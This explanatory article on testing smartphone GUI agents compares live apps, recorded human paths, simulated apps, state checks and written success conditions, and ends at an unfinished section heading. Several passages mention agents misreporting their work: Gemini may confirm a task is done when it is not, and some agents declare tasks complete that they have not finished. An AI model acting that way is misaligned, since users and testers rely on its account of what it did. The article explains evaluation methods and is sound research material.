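# How smartphone agents are tested on live commercial apps

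## What does testing a phone-use agent on a live app involve?

A phone-use agent is an AI system that carries out a user's request by tapping, swiping and typing on a phone's screen. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the agent uses the same menus, search boxes and buttons that a person would. Research papers mostly call these systems mobile GUI (graphical user interface) agents. Researchers test an agent by giving it a list of tasks and counting how many it completes.

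A live app is the real commercial app, connected to its company's servers and used with a real account. Scoring an agent on one is hard because the cart, messages and orders are stored in the company's database, which the tester's program cannot read. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test built on 94 such apps, takes this limitation as its starting point. The tester must infer whether the agent did the job from a recording of the screens and the agent's actions. The app's appearance may also change from one day to the next.

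Phone-use agents reached ordinary buyers in 2026. In March, Google's Gemini assistant began operating six third-party apps, including Uber and Starbucks. Google (2026) announced support for more than 40 in July, and by 12 November Siddiqui (2026), in *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, had found 114 on the list that Google sends to Android phones, though some did not yet work. In China, Nubia launched a phone with the Doubao assistant built in in September, starting at 5,999 yuan (TechNode, *Nubia NaviX Ultra, the second-generation Doubao Phone, launches from RMB 5,999*, 2026). The AI company StepFun had unveiled a rival in July (Chang, *China’s StepFun beats Apple and OpenAI to ‘world’s first AI phone’*, 2026), and Gizchina's *STEPX Neo Is an AI Phone That Wants to Replace App Controls* (2026) puts its October launch price at 3,999 yuan. Nubia claimed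 a task success rate of over 80% at its launch, as reported in 凤凰网's *努比亚NaviX Ultra发布* (2026). A buyer can learn little from that number without knowing which tasks it covers and who judged whether a run had succeeded.

### The agent's loop

Google's developer guide *Android Computer Control* describes the simplest form of the cycle, in which the assistant captures the app's screen, works out an action, applies it, and captures the screen again. Research agents follow the same cycle but keep more records. In *Imagine to Act* (2026), the model receives the current screenshot, the user's goal and a running note of progress, then picks one action. A program sends that action to the phone through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a standard developer's tool for controlling an Android phone from a computer. The program then takes a new screenshot and adds it to the record, and the next step begins.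 Some agents also receive a list of the elements on the screen, with the label and position of each button.

The set of possible actions is small. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses five: click a point, swipe from one point to another, type text, press the back or home button, and terminate with a status of success or failure. The model outputs each point on a grid that runs to 999 in each direction on every phone, and the program rescales it to the phone's screen. On a screen *W* pixels wide, a horizontal coordinate *x* becomes round(*x*/999 × *W*), so *x* = 500 on a 1,080-pixel-wide screen is a tap at pixel 541.

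The app keeps running while the model computes its next action, so the screen can change before the agent taps, which can't happen in a test on frozen screenshots. Sui and colleagues show a run in which the agent correctly picked out a cinema in a list. Before the tap arrived, the app inserted an AI-written answer above the list and pushed the list down, so the tap opened the wrong item.

The loop ends when the agent terminates it or the run reaches a limit on steps or time. Testers choose what counts as a step. In *Trace2World* (2026), which rebuilds apps for training agents, rejected actions and decisions to wait both count. Its evaluator determines whether the agent succeeded, regardless of what the agent reports. This rule is sensible because Google warns users on its help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* that Gemini may confirm a task is done when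 it is not.

The full record of one attempt is a trajectory: each screen the agent saw and each action it took, in order. In symbols,

*τ* = ((*o*₁, *a*₁), (*o*₂, *a*₂), …, (*o*_T, *a*_T)),

where *o*_t is the observation at step *t* (the screenshot, plus the list of elements if there is one), *a*_t is the action, and *T* is the number of steps. Behind every screen lies the app's internal state, *s*_t, which is the app's own data. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) treats the whole arrangement as a partially observable Markov decision process. In plain words, each action moves the hidden state on to a new one, and the agent only ever gets a partial view of it through the screen.

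Each trajectory earns a score *y* of 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. The success rate over *N* tasks is the average:

success rate = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*_N) / *N*

*AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula under the name "accuracy". It gives no partial credit, so an agent that orders one pizza instead of two scores the same as one that never found the restaurant.

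### One errand from start to finish

On an invented shopping app, a run for the request "find the cheapest USB-C cable rated above 4.5, put two in the cart, do not pay" might go like this.

| Step | What the screen shows | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The phone's home screen | Open the shopping app |
| 2 | The app's front page, with a search box | Tap the search box |
| 3 | An empty search box and the keyboard | Type "usb-c cable" |
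| 4 | A list of suggested searches | Tap "usb-c cable" |
| 5 | Results in the app's own order, sponsored listings on top | Tap "Price: low to high" |
| 6 | Results by price: $3.99 with 4.3 stars, then $4.49 with 4.6 stars | Tap the $4.49 cable |
| 7 | The cable's own page, quantity 1 | Tap the plus sign |
| 8 | The same page, quantity 2 | Tap "Add to cart" |
| 9 | A brief "Added to cart" message above a "Buy now" button | Terminate, status success |

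The ban on letting the agent pay matches how the products work. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) had Gemini fill a grocery order and repeat a coffee order, and both times Gemini left the final payment to the user.

The evidence that this run succeeded is spread across the table. Only the results list at step 6 shows that the agent had a good reason to pass over a cheaper cable. The quantity appears at step 8. The cart never appears, and it now holds three cables if an earlier run left one there. That is a realistic worry, because Google tells users that items may remain in the cart when they do not complete an order. Sui and colleagues make the general point that the last screen is not enough to judge a run, because decisive details appear briefly in the middle and later screens replace them.

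The wording of a task can also be ambiguous. "Cheapest" may or may not include postage, and a two-pack may or may not count as two cables. When Siddiqui asked Gemini to order a meal through the Indian delivery app Zomato, the cart held the right dish in the right portion size, plus a free dessert. Most people would call that a success, but it would fail under a rule that the cart must hold only the requested dish.

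### Recorded screens, simulated apps and live apps

Testers can put the cable errand to an agent in three settings, and these differ mainly in what the tester gets to see.

Tests on recorded screens use saved screenshots instead of a running app. A person has done the errand once, and their recorded actions form a reference path. The tester shows the agent each screenshot, asks for the next action, and compares it with the person's. Step accuracy is the share of single actions that match. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) describes this as the method of the early tests, and says it is easy to run on a large scale but doesn't account for other valid paths or an agent's ability to recover from a mistake. An agent that filtered by rating before it sorted by price would lose marks at step 5, even though its action was valid.

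A simulated app is a working copy built for testing, whose data the tester can set, read and reset. Feng and colleagues made 17 of them, modelled on Amazon, WhatsApp, Uber Eats and other popular apps. AI coding agents wrote candidate versions, and human developers corrected them. In *Benchmarking General Mobile Assistants in Challenging Real-World Scenarios*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead used open-source projects, including a general shopping app, and ran the servers themselves. Open-source apps like these serve the same purpose as purpose-built copies because whoever runs the server can read the database.

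That access lets the tester use a state check, a program that reads the internal state after the run to decide whether the agent did the task. Before the cable errand, the tester loads a known catalogue and an empty cart. The program can then work out the right answer, *c*\*, as the lowest-priced cable with a rating above 4.5. Whatever route the agent took, the run passes if the cart holds exactly two of *c*\* and the list of orders has not grown. The checker in *OpenMobile-2* (2026) works this way on commercial-style apps. It doesn't use screenshots, the trajectory or a model judge, which is an AI model that reads a trajectory and decides whether the agent completed the task. AndroidWorld, a widely used set of 116 tasks, also relies on state checks. A state check can give the wrong result if its condition is badly written, as the free dessert suggests, but it applies the same condition to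 every run.

The same program would have nothing to read on a live app, because the phone displays what the company's servers send it and the authoritative record of the cart stays on those servers. Sui and colleagues describe the databases, the servers' responses and the complete description of the screen layout as entirely inaccessible. Feng and colleagues more cautiously call access to such data "often infeasible". According to Google's guide, an assistant can still operate an app without any changes by its maker because it works from screenshots, but this doesn't give anyone access to the data behind the screen.

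A tester who owns the account could open the cart by hand after each run. This helps, but the tester still sees only a screen, the check takes time on every run, and it can't show whether a cable was already in the cart unless someone also looked beforehand. A human or machine judge of a live run therefore has to reach a verdict from *τ*, whereas a state check computes one from the final internal state *s*_T. The judge can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a failed run judged successful, such as the cart with three cables, and a false fail is a successful run judged failed.

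Testers also lose control over the starting point. Feng and colleagues show that, for the same task on live apps, search suggestions and cart contents can differ at different times or on different devices. Either difference would disrupt the cable run, which relies on a suggestion at step 4 and an empty cart at step 8. Drift is any change in the app, its content or the account that makes the same task differ between runs. An environment error is a problem not caused by the agent, such as an expired login or a network failure, that ruins the run.

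Testers accept these difficulties because agents will face them in real use. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the AI laboratory of the phone maker vivo, says simulated environments fail to reproduce security challenges, CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out), account states, pop-up adverts, unsteady networks and the many versions of large apps in use at once. According to vivo, these problems dominate agents' failures in real use. The company has a reason to emphasise them because it trains its own agent entirely on real phones, but it also acknowledges that runs on real devices are slow, hard to reset and "fragile to verify".

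### How a live test set comes together

AndroidDaily is a good example to examine in detail. Most of its authors work at StepFun, which sells an agent phone and has its own models in the comparison, though those models ranked well below the leaders.

Sui and colleagues chose the 94 apps from download rankings and public figures on active users, and wrote 350 tasks for them. They wrote more tasks for heavily used apps and covered only the most essential uses of less popular ones. The video editor CapCut appears in 31 tasks, and the social apps rednote and Douyin and the photo editor Meitu appear in 30 each. The success rate on this set therefore gives more weight to what people do most often on their phones, and is a poor measure of how well an agent handles any one of the less popular apps.

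Of the 350 tasks, 173 require the agent to find or compare information, 99 to create something or communicate, and 78 to carry out an operation such as a purchase or a booking. Some instructions are exact ("order a luxury car from Location A to Location B") and some are as loose as "play something funny". Each task comes with a written guideline that sets out what must and must not happen, and 226 of the guidelines contain three or more constraints. The cable errand would be in this group, since it specifies the price, the rating, the quantity and when to stop. A model judge called GRADE later compares the agent's trajectory with the guideline.

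Covering many apps costs less with live apps than with simulated ones. AppSim-Bench has 557 tasks, more than AndroidDaily, but only 17 apps. That is about 33 tasks per app, compared with fewer than four in AndroidDaily. Someone has to build every simulated app, so it makes sense to use each one for many tasks. Live apps don't have to be built for the benchmark, but every test run on them adds expense.

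Sui and colleagues ran their tests on real Android phones controlled through ADB, using their own research accounts. Before each session, they put the phone into the state the task required, with the account logged in and any necessary content in place. A person watched throughout and could step in if the screen went dark or the system interrupted the run. The monitor could also abort a run that was heading for a forbidden action, such as a payment, but did not otherwise influence the agent's decisions.

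Each run could last at most 60 steps and 40 minutes. If every run took the full 40 minutes, one agent would need about 233 hours on a single phone to attempt all 350 tasks, and the study compared twelve models. The time limit also affects the results, because runs that exceed it count as failures, although some might have succeeded with another ten minutes. An agent that uses all 60 steps has an average of 40 seconds for each, and Gemini 3 Pro took 30 seconds per step just to return an answer. Sui and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's longer runs frequently went over the time limit.

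Every agent got one attempt at each task, a rule known as pass@1. With 350 tasks, a single changed verdict moves the success rate by 0.29 percentage points. An agent may act differently on a second try because its model assigns probabilities to possible actions and may not pick the same one each time. Sui and colleagues did not repeat runs to measure this variation, citing the 40-minute sessions.

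## What does matching an agent's actions against a recorded human path measure?

Before researchers ran phone-use agents on working apps, they scored them by comparing their actions with recorded human actions. In *Mapping Natural Language Instructions to Mobile UI Action Sequences*, Li, He and colleagues (2020) introduced PixelHelp, a dataset that pairs 187 English instructions with the actions people performed on an emulated phone. Their model reproduced the complete human sequence 70.59% of the time. Later datasets are far larger, but the procedure has hardly changed.

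The tester compares the agent's action with the person's, then shows the agent the next recorded screen regardless of its answer, usually with a list of what the person has done so far. The agent's taps never reach an app. The method therefore measures how often an agent picks the same next action as one particular person, starting each time from a screen that person had reached.

### When two actions count as the same

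Two people rarely tap the same pixel, so the tester needs a rule for what counts as a match. In *Android in the Wild*, Rawles, Li and colleagues (2023) published 715,142 recordings of 30,378 different instructions, with an average of 6.5 steps per task. Under their rules, two actions can match only if they are the same type. Two taps match if the distance between them is at most 14% of the screen, or if both land inside the same on-screen element after the program enlarges its outline to 240% of its original size. Two swipes match if both are mainly vertical or both mainly horizontal. The paper's section on matching gives no rule for comparing typed text.

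These rules accept some wrong actions. On a screen 1,080 pixels wide, 14% of the width is 151 pixels, which could easily cover the distance between the plus and minus signs beside a quantity, so a tap on one could match a tap on the other. A swipe up also matches a swipe down.

*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) uses stricter matching rules. Its dataset, AndroidControl, holds 15,283 recordings from 833 apps, averaging 5.5 steps each. The agent's tap must fall inside the element that the person tapped, which is the same test Android uses to register a finger's tap on a button. Any text the agent types and the direction of any swipe must match the person's. The rules also treat the system's back action as equivalent to tapping an on-screen "Back" button, and opening an app by name as equivalent to tapping the element with that name.

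Researchers still use both ways of judging a tap. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) reports one measure with a radius of 14% of the screen's width and another that requires the tap to land inside the target. The same agent can score differently under each, so step accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

### Step accuracy and whole-path accuracy

Step accuracy counts each matching action separately. Whole-path accuracy, which is stricter, is the share of tasks in which every action matches the person's.

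An agent can match a high share of individual steps but a much lower share of whole paths. If it matches each step with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it matches a whole path of *T* steps with probability *p*^T. At 95% per step, it would match the whole path on an eight-step task with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. To match the whole path on 95% of such tasks, it would need to match about 99.4% of steps.

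Real errors are not quite independent. In *Enabling Conversational Interaction with Mobile UI using Large Language Models* (2022), the best set-up picked the right element 80.36% of the time on PixelHelp and got 45.0% of whole sequences right. PixelHelp tasks average 4.2 steps, so the formula gives about 40% for whole sequences. One likely reason for the difference is that errors cluster in the hard tasks, so more of the easy ones have none.

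Agents match the whole recorded path much less often as tasks get longer. In the AndroidControl study, Li and colleagues trained a model that matched 64–71% of steps on five- and six-step tasks, but it matched the whole path on 21.3% of the five-step tasks and only 7.6% of the six-step ones.

### Valid routes that nobody recorded

Whole-path accuracy can also be too low, because one valid action that differs from the person's makes the whole task count as failed. On the cable errand, an agent that opened the filter menu at step 5, capped the price at $5 and compared the few remaining cables would still reach the $4.49 cable. If it matched the person everywhere else, it would score eight steps out of nine, or 89%, but zero for the whole path.

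*GUI-Libra* (2026) sets out the problem formally. At any screen,

P(valid action) = P(recorded action) + P(valid but unrecorded action),

and the test only observes the first term on the right. Two agents with the same step accuracy can therefore differ in how often they act sensibly.

There is good evidence that the second term is large. Rawles and colleagues had people judge some of their agent's runs and found that whole-path matching gave a lower bound on true success. One cause was that the phone's back button and an app's own back button do the same thing but are in different places on the screen. The judges failed a run for any incorrect action, even if the agent later corrected it, so a more lenient standard would have widened the gap. Some recordings are also flawed. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) found that about 30% of AndroidControl was ambiguous, open to other valid solutions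 or factually wrong.

Im, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *MobiBench*, found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step. They infer that scoring against a single recorded path has up to a 66% chance of penalising a valid action. That upper figure is right if agents choose evenly among the valid actions, but most agents probably favour the obvious one, as people do.

### Mistakes and recovery

A recording contains only the screens that the person saw. If the agent taps the wrong cable at step 6, the tester has no screenshot of that cable's page to show it next. The tester can stop the test or move the agent to the right page, but neither shows whether the agent would have noticed its mistake and gone back. AndroidControl's recordings also contain few corrections to compare against, because Li and colleagues told the people making them to avoid unnecessary actions.

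Matching against a recorded path biases the two scores in opposite directions. Whole-path accuracy underrates an agent that corrects itself. *UItron* (2025) gives this as a reason its results in running apps differ from those on recordings, where one failed step fails the task. Step accuracy overrates an agent that gets lost, because the tester puts it back on the person's path after every error.

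The person's history also helps the agent. As Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *UI-S1*, an agent in real use works from its own earlier actions and reasoning, including the bad ones. A model that does well with a clean human history may do much worse with its own.

### Accepting several actions at each step

MobiBench accounts for unrecorded routes by accepting other correct actions besides the recorded ones. Im and colleagues took 508 tasks in 66 apps from existing collections and kept one default path for each. Two AI models proposed other actions that would also advance the task. Human annotators removed the bad suggestions and added missing ones, and three of them checked each step and decided by majority vote. On the cable errand, the list for step 5 would include both the sort button and the filter menu.

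If the agent picks any action on the list, it passes the step and the tester shows the next screen of the default path. The tester also rewrites the agent's history as if it had taken the default action. This way, annotators don't have to record every combination of routes. For the AndroidWorld tasks, they had to visit 991 pages, compared with an estimated 6,533 to record every path.

To test the method, Im and colleagues scored one agent built on GPT-4.1 in four ways on 105 AndroidWorld tasks. Three human judges read full records of the agent's runs in the working apps, and their judgments served as the standard.

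| Scoring method | All 105 tasks | 43 tasks with the simplest screens | 16 tasks with the most crowded screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 32.27% | 46.51% | 17.36% |
| State checks | 30.63% | 44.57% | 14.58% |
| Single recorded path | 16.18% | 20.93% | 29.16% |
| Several accepted actions | 33.97% | 41.86% | 47.91% |

Matching against the single path gave about half the success rate that human evaluators did, and accepting more actions removed almost all of that gap. Im and colleagues report this as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, but the figure appears to compare overall success rates, not verdicts on individual tasks. The success rate with more actions accepted, 33.97%, is 5.3% higher than the evaluators' 32.27%, and subtracting 5.3 from 100 gives the reported agreement almost exactly. The same calculation reproduces their figures for state checks (94.90%) and the single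 path (50.15%).

The last column suggests that many of the individual verdicts were wrong even though the overall rate was right. On the most crowded screens, MobiBench passed nearly three times as many runs as the human judges did. Im and colleagues explain that the default path is often the shortest one. An agent that picks a valid but longer path gets credit for the choice, and then the tester returns it to the short path, so it never has to finish the harder one. This group has only 16 tasks, so the exact size of the error is uncertain, but the method did worst on the tasks most like those in busy commercial apps.

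The choice of scoring method also affects comparisons between models. When the scoring accepted several actions, the best set-ups of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 42.72% and 32.68%. When it accepted only a single path, the same set-ups scored 27.36% and 23.03%, and GPT-4.1's lead shrank from about ten points to about four.

### Joining recordings into a graph

Another fix lets the agent move among saved screens. The tester merges many recordings into a graph, in which each node is a screen and each link is an action that leads to another screen. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of agents for older users, does this with several human recordings of each task. The agent succeeds if it reaches the final node and declares that it has finished. The test allows 50 pixels of error on a tap and small differences in typed text.

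*SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) built a much larger graph without human recordings. It used an existing collection of about 3.1 million pages, which a program had saved while exploring 49 popular apps. AI models then wrote instructions to fit routes through the graph, and the main set contains 12,854 of these instructions. The study tested agents on a sample of 800, scoring them first against a single path and then as they moved freely through the graph for up to 20 or 25 steps.

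Not every agent scored higher in the graph than on the single path. With Mobile-Agent-v2, a program that manages a model's planning and checks its actions, GPT-4o rose from 13.5% on the single path to 25.5% in the graph on the simpler tasks. Qwen-VL-Max, using a different program called AppAgent-v1, fell from 20.5% to 12.6%. The graph gives credit for other routes but no longer returns the agent to the right path after an error, so the difference between the two scores combines both effects. Xu and colleagues observe that agents in the graph were more likely to get stuck on wrong routes.

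A graph still contains only the screens that a person or program saved. SMAN-Bench accepts searches only from a prepared list, so an agent that typed "USB-C lead" instead of "usb-c cable" could fail because of its wording. Checking for essential states, the screen conditions that every correct route must meet, avoids this problem because it doesn't require a saved graph of the app.

Xu and colleagues also used recordings to test two difficulties that clean paths leave out, one of which is advertising. They inserted a single advert into each of 2,504 existing recordings, and the step accuracy of OS-Atlas-7B, a model trained for phone use, fell from 48.6% to 45.1%. On the advert screens, it was right 21.7% of the time. In a separate set of 100 tasks from apps full of adverts and pop-ups, Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 15.5%, compared with 39.0% of the complex tasks in the main set. The advert-heavy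 tasks were also longer, averaging 12.74 steps against 8.21, so adverts may not account for the whole difference.

Another 100 tasks test the other difficulty, vague requests. The user asks for a MacBook, for example, without giving the model, memory or colour, and the agent can ask for the missing details. All six models tested had higher step accuracy than with the full instruction, by 2.0 to 9.2 percentage points under AppAgent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the details arriving one at a time, on the screen where the agent needs them. However, the answers are written in advance, and agents trained to work without a managing program struggled to ask questions that matched those answers.

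### Agreement with success in running apps

Several studies have checked whether agents that score well on recordings also do well in working apps. Lu and colleagues compared models' scores on AndroidControl, a set of recordings, with their success rates in the working apps of AndroidWorld. The AndroidControl scores accounted for a little under half of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.470). For GUI Odyssey, another set of recordings, R² was 0.398.

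They then changed the test in two ways. The agent kept its own earlier actions and reasoning in its history, and each task ended at the first mismatch. R² rose to 0.934 with recordings from the same dataset. This suggests that much of the earlier test's weakness came from giving the agent the recording's history and returning it to the recorded path after a mismatch, and less from the recordings themselves. The new score is better at ranking models than at predicting how often they succeed. UI-TARS-7B, for example, completed 14.0% of the recorded paths but 33.0% of the AndroidWorld tasks.

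In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar change on six models. They kept the model's own history where it matched the person's and used the recorded history elsewhere. This also brought the scores closer to AndroidWorld results, but they describe it as an approximation, not a substitute for running the apps.

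On desktop computers, *OpenCUA* (2025) found a clear relationship between step accuracy on recordings and success in live runs of at most 15 steps. The limit matters because it leaves agents few steps to recover from errors, an ability that matching against recordings doesn't measure.

These results don't establish how well the method predicts success on live commercial apps. AndroidWorld uses simpler, open-source apps, and Im and colleagues found 22.7% fewer elements on its screens than on those from their other three sources. Even if the recordings predict a model's rank on AndroidWorld well, that rank may not hold in a shopping app full of adverts.

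### What recorded paths are still good for

Matching an agent's actions against a recorded path requires no phone, account or protection against accidental purchases, and Im and colleagues found that running the apps took about five times as long. People without programming skills can record the paths, whereas AndroidWorld's state checks took 17,458 lines of code for 116 tasks. This makes it practical to cover many apps. Qu and colleagues collected 16,080 tasks from 674 Chinese apps for training and testing, about seven times as many apps as AndroidDaily covers.

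Matching against a recorded path is also exactly repeatable. A cable recorded at $4.49 will cost $4.49 in every test, so a developer who changes one part of an agent can attribute a clear change in its score to that part. Im and colleagues used this to examine a common feature in which the agent reviews each action before carrying it out. With GPT-4.1, the review corrected 80 wrong actions but replaced 127 right ones with wrong ones. A live success rate would show that the feature did harm, but finding out why would mean going through the runs by hand.

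Step-by-step scores are especially useful for finding where an agent is weak. GUI-Owl 7B, a small model trained for phone use, completed none of the MobiBench tasks. When Im and colleagues left out the steps for opening the app and declaring the task finished, it completed 36.22%. They suggest that such models get too little practice at these two actions, which each occur only once per task. The model that Li and colleagues trained on AndroidControl had a similar fault. It recognised that a task was over only 38.6% of the time, and 30.7% of the time it tried to scroll instead. On the cable errand, an agent like that could put the right two cables in the cart and then carry on shopping.

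## How can written conditions detect success from screens and actions?

A written condition lists only what must appear in any successful run, so the agent can choose its own route instead of matching a reference path, which lists everything one person did to complete the task. The agent works in the running app while a program records its screens and actions. Another program then searches the record for the required items, so nobody has to look at the run.

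Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileBench-OL*, set two standards for these conditions. A condition is complete if every successful trajectory meets it, and sound if no failed trajectory does. If *C*(*τ*) = 1 means that trajectory *τ* meets the condition, and *y* = 1 means that the agent really did the task, then

completeness: if *y* = 1, then *C*(*τ*) = 1

soundness: if *C*(*τ*) = 1, then *y* = 1

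An incomplete condition leaves out some valid ways to complete the task, so it marks some successful runs as failures. Loosening it to accept another valid route often makes it unsound, meaning that it also passes some failed runs.

### Essential states

*LlamaTouch* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bases its test on essential states, which every correct route must pass through. One of its tasks is to open Microsoft Excel, installing it if necessary, and go to the login page. The two essential states are that Excel is open and that it is showing the login page, so it makes no difference whether the agent had to install Excel first.

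The test has 496 tasks in 57 Android apps. To prepare a task, a person completes it while a program saves each screenshot along with the view hierarchy, Android's list of the elements on the screen. The program numbers these elements, and the annotator picks the ones that matter and chooses how each should match. For the task of emptying a shopping cart at the retailer Best Buy, the annotator picked the text "Your cart is empty" on the last screen and another element there that showed the page was the cart.

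After an agent's run, the program first looks for a screen that serves the same purpose as the annotated one. It compares the names of their activities, which are Android's labels for the parts of an app. Some apps use one activity for many pages, so the program can also compare the screens' contents. It converts each screen's contents into a list of numbers, *u* or *v*, and calculates their cosine similarity:

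cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The screens match if the result is above 0.85. The program then checks the chosen elements. An exact match requires the same text and other attributes, such as whether a box is ticked. An approximate match compares meanings, so a search for "Excel" can match one for "Microsoft Excel". Annotators can also require that the agent makes a particular tap, that an element is absent, or that an app appears on the phone's list of installed apps. The run passes if it matches all the essential states in order.

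The program relies mostly on exact matching to detect failed runs. When Zhang and colleagues turned it off, the program passed 86.77% of runs, while human judges passed 6.14%. This is probably mainly because at most 75 of the 496 tasks include an approximate match, so the program had nothing left to check in most tasks.

In 441 of the 496 tasks, all the essential states are on a single screen. Checking one screen works for confirming that a cart is empty, but it would work less well for the cable errand, where the prices appear on one screen and the quantity on another.

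### Conditions on elements and taps

MobileBench-OL, from the phone maker Xiaomi, tests agents on 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps, using physical phones and real accounts. The Base group has 310 tasks in 12 popular apps, and another 340 tasks cover 68 less common apps. There are also 60 long tasks and 60 that require exploring an app's menus. The remaining 310 repeat the Base tasks with added disturbances such as pop-ups, so there are 770 different tasks.

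Wu and colleagues write their conditions in a notation based on XPath, a standard language for finding items in an XML file. Android can export the view hierarchy as such a file, with several attributes for each element, of which the element's text is the most useful. The resource identifier (the developer's internal name for the element) and the package (which identifies the app) help narrow the search. An element's position is unreliable because it can change between visits. A condition can instead check whether the agent's tap landed inside the element, wherever it was at the time.

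One task is to change the profile picture in the video app Bilibili to a random one. To pass, the agent must tap inside a Bilibili element labelled "Avatar" or "Change Avatar", then inside another Bilibili element labelled "Shuffle". It can reach the profile page by any route. The condition doesn't check the picture afterwards, so a run would pass even if the app failed to save the change.

The condition for finding a subway route between two Beijing stations in the map app Amap checks a single screen and does not require any taps. The screen must show the "Public Transportation" tab selected, a starting point containing "South Railway Station" and a destination containing "Fengtai Station". The identifiers distinguish the starting point from the destination, so a route in the wrong direction fails. However, the condition checks the tab but not the type of route, so a bus route between the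 same stations would apparently pass.

Some tasks can be checked by either the screen or the action. For the task "Navigate to My Favorites", the condition can require the favourites page, which has a selected "Favorites" tab next to an unselected "Following" tab, or it can require a tap on the "My Favorites" button. The tap target must cover the whole row, because tapping the star beside the words also works. Checking for the page is safer because it shows that the app responded to the tap.

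Someone who writes a condition from one recording can easily overlook other valid runs. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the task is to delete YouTube, and an annotator might require a tap on "Uninstall". That condition would fail an agent that correctly found that the app wasn't installed. Wu and colleagues handle some cases like this by accepting either of two outcomes. A daily sign-in passes if the agent taps "Sign In" or if the screen shows "Signed in today". This prevents a false fail, but it makes the task easier for any agent that attempts it later the same day.

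To find other gaps, Wu and colleagues collected at least five runs of every task, some by people and some by UI-TARS-1.5, a model trained to operate apps. A program applied the draft condition to each run. Experts then checked the results and corrected the condition where they were wrong. *MobiFlow* (2026) also uses several runs of each task, but merges the successful ones into a graph of states.

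Five runs are enough to reveal common routes but not rare ones. If one successful run in five takes a particular route, five independent successful runs have about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of missing it. Experts also corrected the conditions using runs by UI-TARS-1.5, which may have given that model an advantage. It later had the highest success rate in four of the five groups of tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the final conditions matched human judgments on 97.5% of runs, but all of those runs were also by UI-TARS-1.5.

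### Conditions for the cable errand

Suppose the right answer to the cable errand is the $4.49 cable and its title is "Volta USB-C". In the style of MobileBench-OL, the main condition might be:

```
//*[contains(@text, "Volta USB-C") and contains(@resource-id, "title")]
and //*[@text="2" and contains(@resource-id, "quantity")]
and //*[@text="Add to cart" and bbox_contains_point(@bounds, $point)]
```

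The first two lines require a screen that shows the right cable and a quantity of two. The third requires the agent's tap, `$point`, to land inside the "Add to cart" button on that screen. The run described earlier would pass.

An agent that added one cable and then raised the quantity in the cart would fail, even though it did the job. The tester can fix this by also accepting a cart page that shows the cable with a quantity of two. But if an earlier run left two cables in the cart, an agent could pass just by opening the cart. To enforce the ban on paying, the tester would also require that no tap lands on "Place order" and no screen shows an order confirmation.

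Whether the agent chose the cheapest cable is harder to check. A tester could look up the right cable just before the run and put its title in the condition, but a price change could make the condition wrong within the hour. The tester could instead require the agent to sort by price and tap the first cable with a high enough rating, but this would fail an agent that found the same cable with a price filter.

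In one MobileBench-OL task, the agent must open the top-ranked novel in a reading app, set the font size to 18 and choose the system font. The success condition requires a tap on the ranking list and checks both font settings, but it doesn't identify the novel. An agent that opened the second-ranked novel and set the font correctly could therefore pass.

### Four outcomes and a partial score

MobileBench-OL sorts runs by whether they met all the conditions and how they ended. The step limit is three times the number of steps in the human recording.

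| | Agent declares the task complete | Agent reaches the step limit |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions met | Success | Overdue termination |
| Some conditions not met | Early termination | Failure |

Only the top-left outcome counts towards the success rate. The others can matter just as much to a user. For example, an early termination means the agent reported finishing a job it hadn't done. T3A, an agent that reads a text description of the screen, succeeded on 21.61% of the Base tasks and terminated early on 73.87%. UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded on 60.97% and terminated early on 17.42%.

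Wu and colleagues also calculate a partial score. They divide each task's condition into sub-conditions, such as the two taps in the avatar task, and report the share that the agent met, however the run ended. This score is usually close to the success rate on the Base tasks, but differs widely from it on the 60 long tasks, each of which takes a person at least 20 steps.

| Agent | Base: success rate | Base: partial score | Long tasks: success rate | Long tasks: partial score |
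|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60.97% | 64.84% | 15.00% | 45.25% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 46.77% | 57.06% | 1.67% | 19.74% |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 46.45% | 48.66% | 3.33% | 19.26% |
| M3A | 40.65% | 43.88% | 3.33% | 18.12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.61% | 37.63% | 0.00% | 16.30% |

UI-TARS-1.5 completed nine of the long tasks. If the partial score is an average over tasks, its other 51 runs met about 36% of their sub-conditions on average. In one of those runs, it had to find a popular recent Minecraft video, like it, add it to the favourites, sort the comments by time, like the top one and post a reply with a smiling emoji. The agent didn't add the video to the favourites or sort the comments, and it couldn't find the emoji.

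The partial score helps developers distinguish between agents that complete almost no tasks. Qwen2.5-VL and GPT-4o both had a success rate of zero on the long tasks, but their partial scores were 16.30% and 7.27%. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents on desktop computers, gives partial credit for the same reason and has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task.

A result can earn a high partial score and still be unusable. One long task is to prepare a courier order with two addresses, two names and two phone numbers. If each is a sub-condition, an agent that gets one phone number wrong still earns most of the credit, but the courier can't call the customer.

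The gap between the partial score and the success rate can also come mainly from overdue terminations, where the agent meets every condition but fails to stop. On the Base tasks, UI-TARS-7B's partial score is 10.3 points above its success rate, and overdue terminations account for 7.4 of those points.

### Keywords first, then a model

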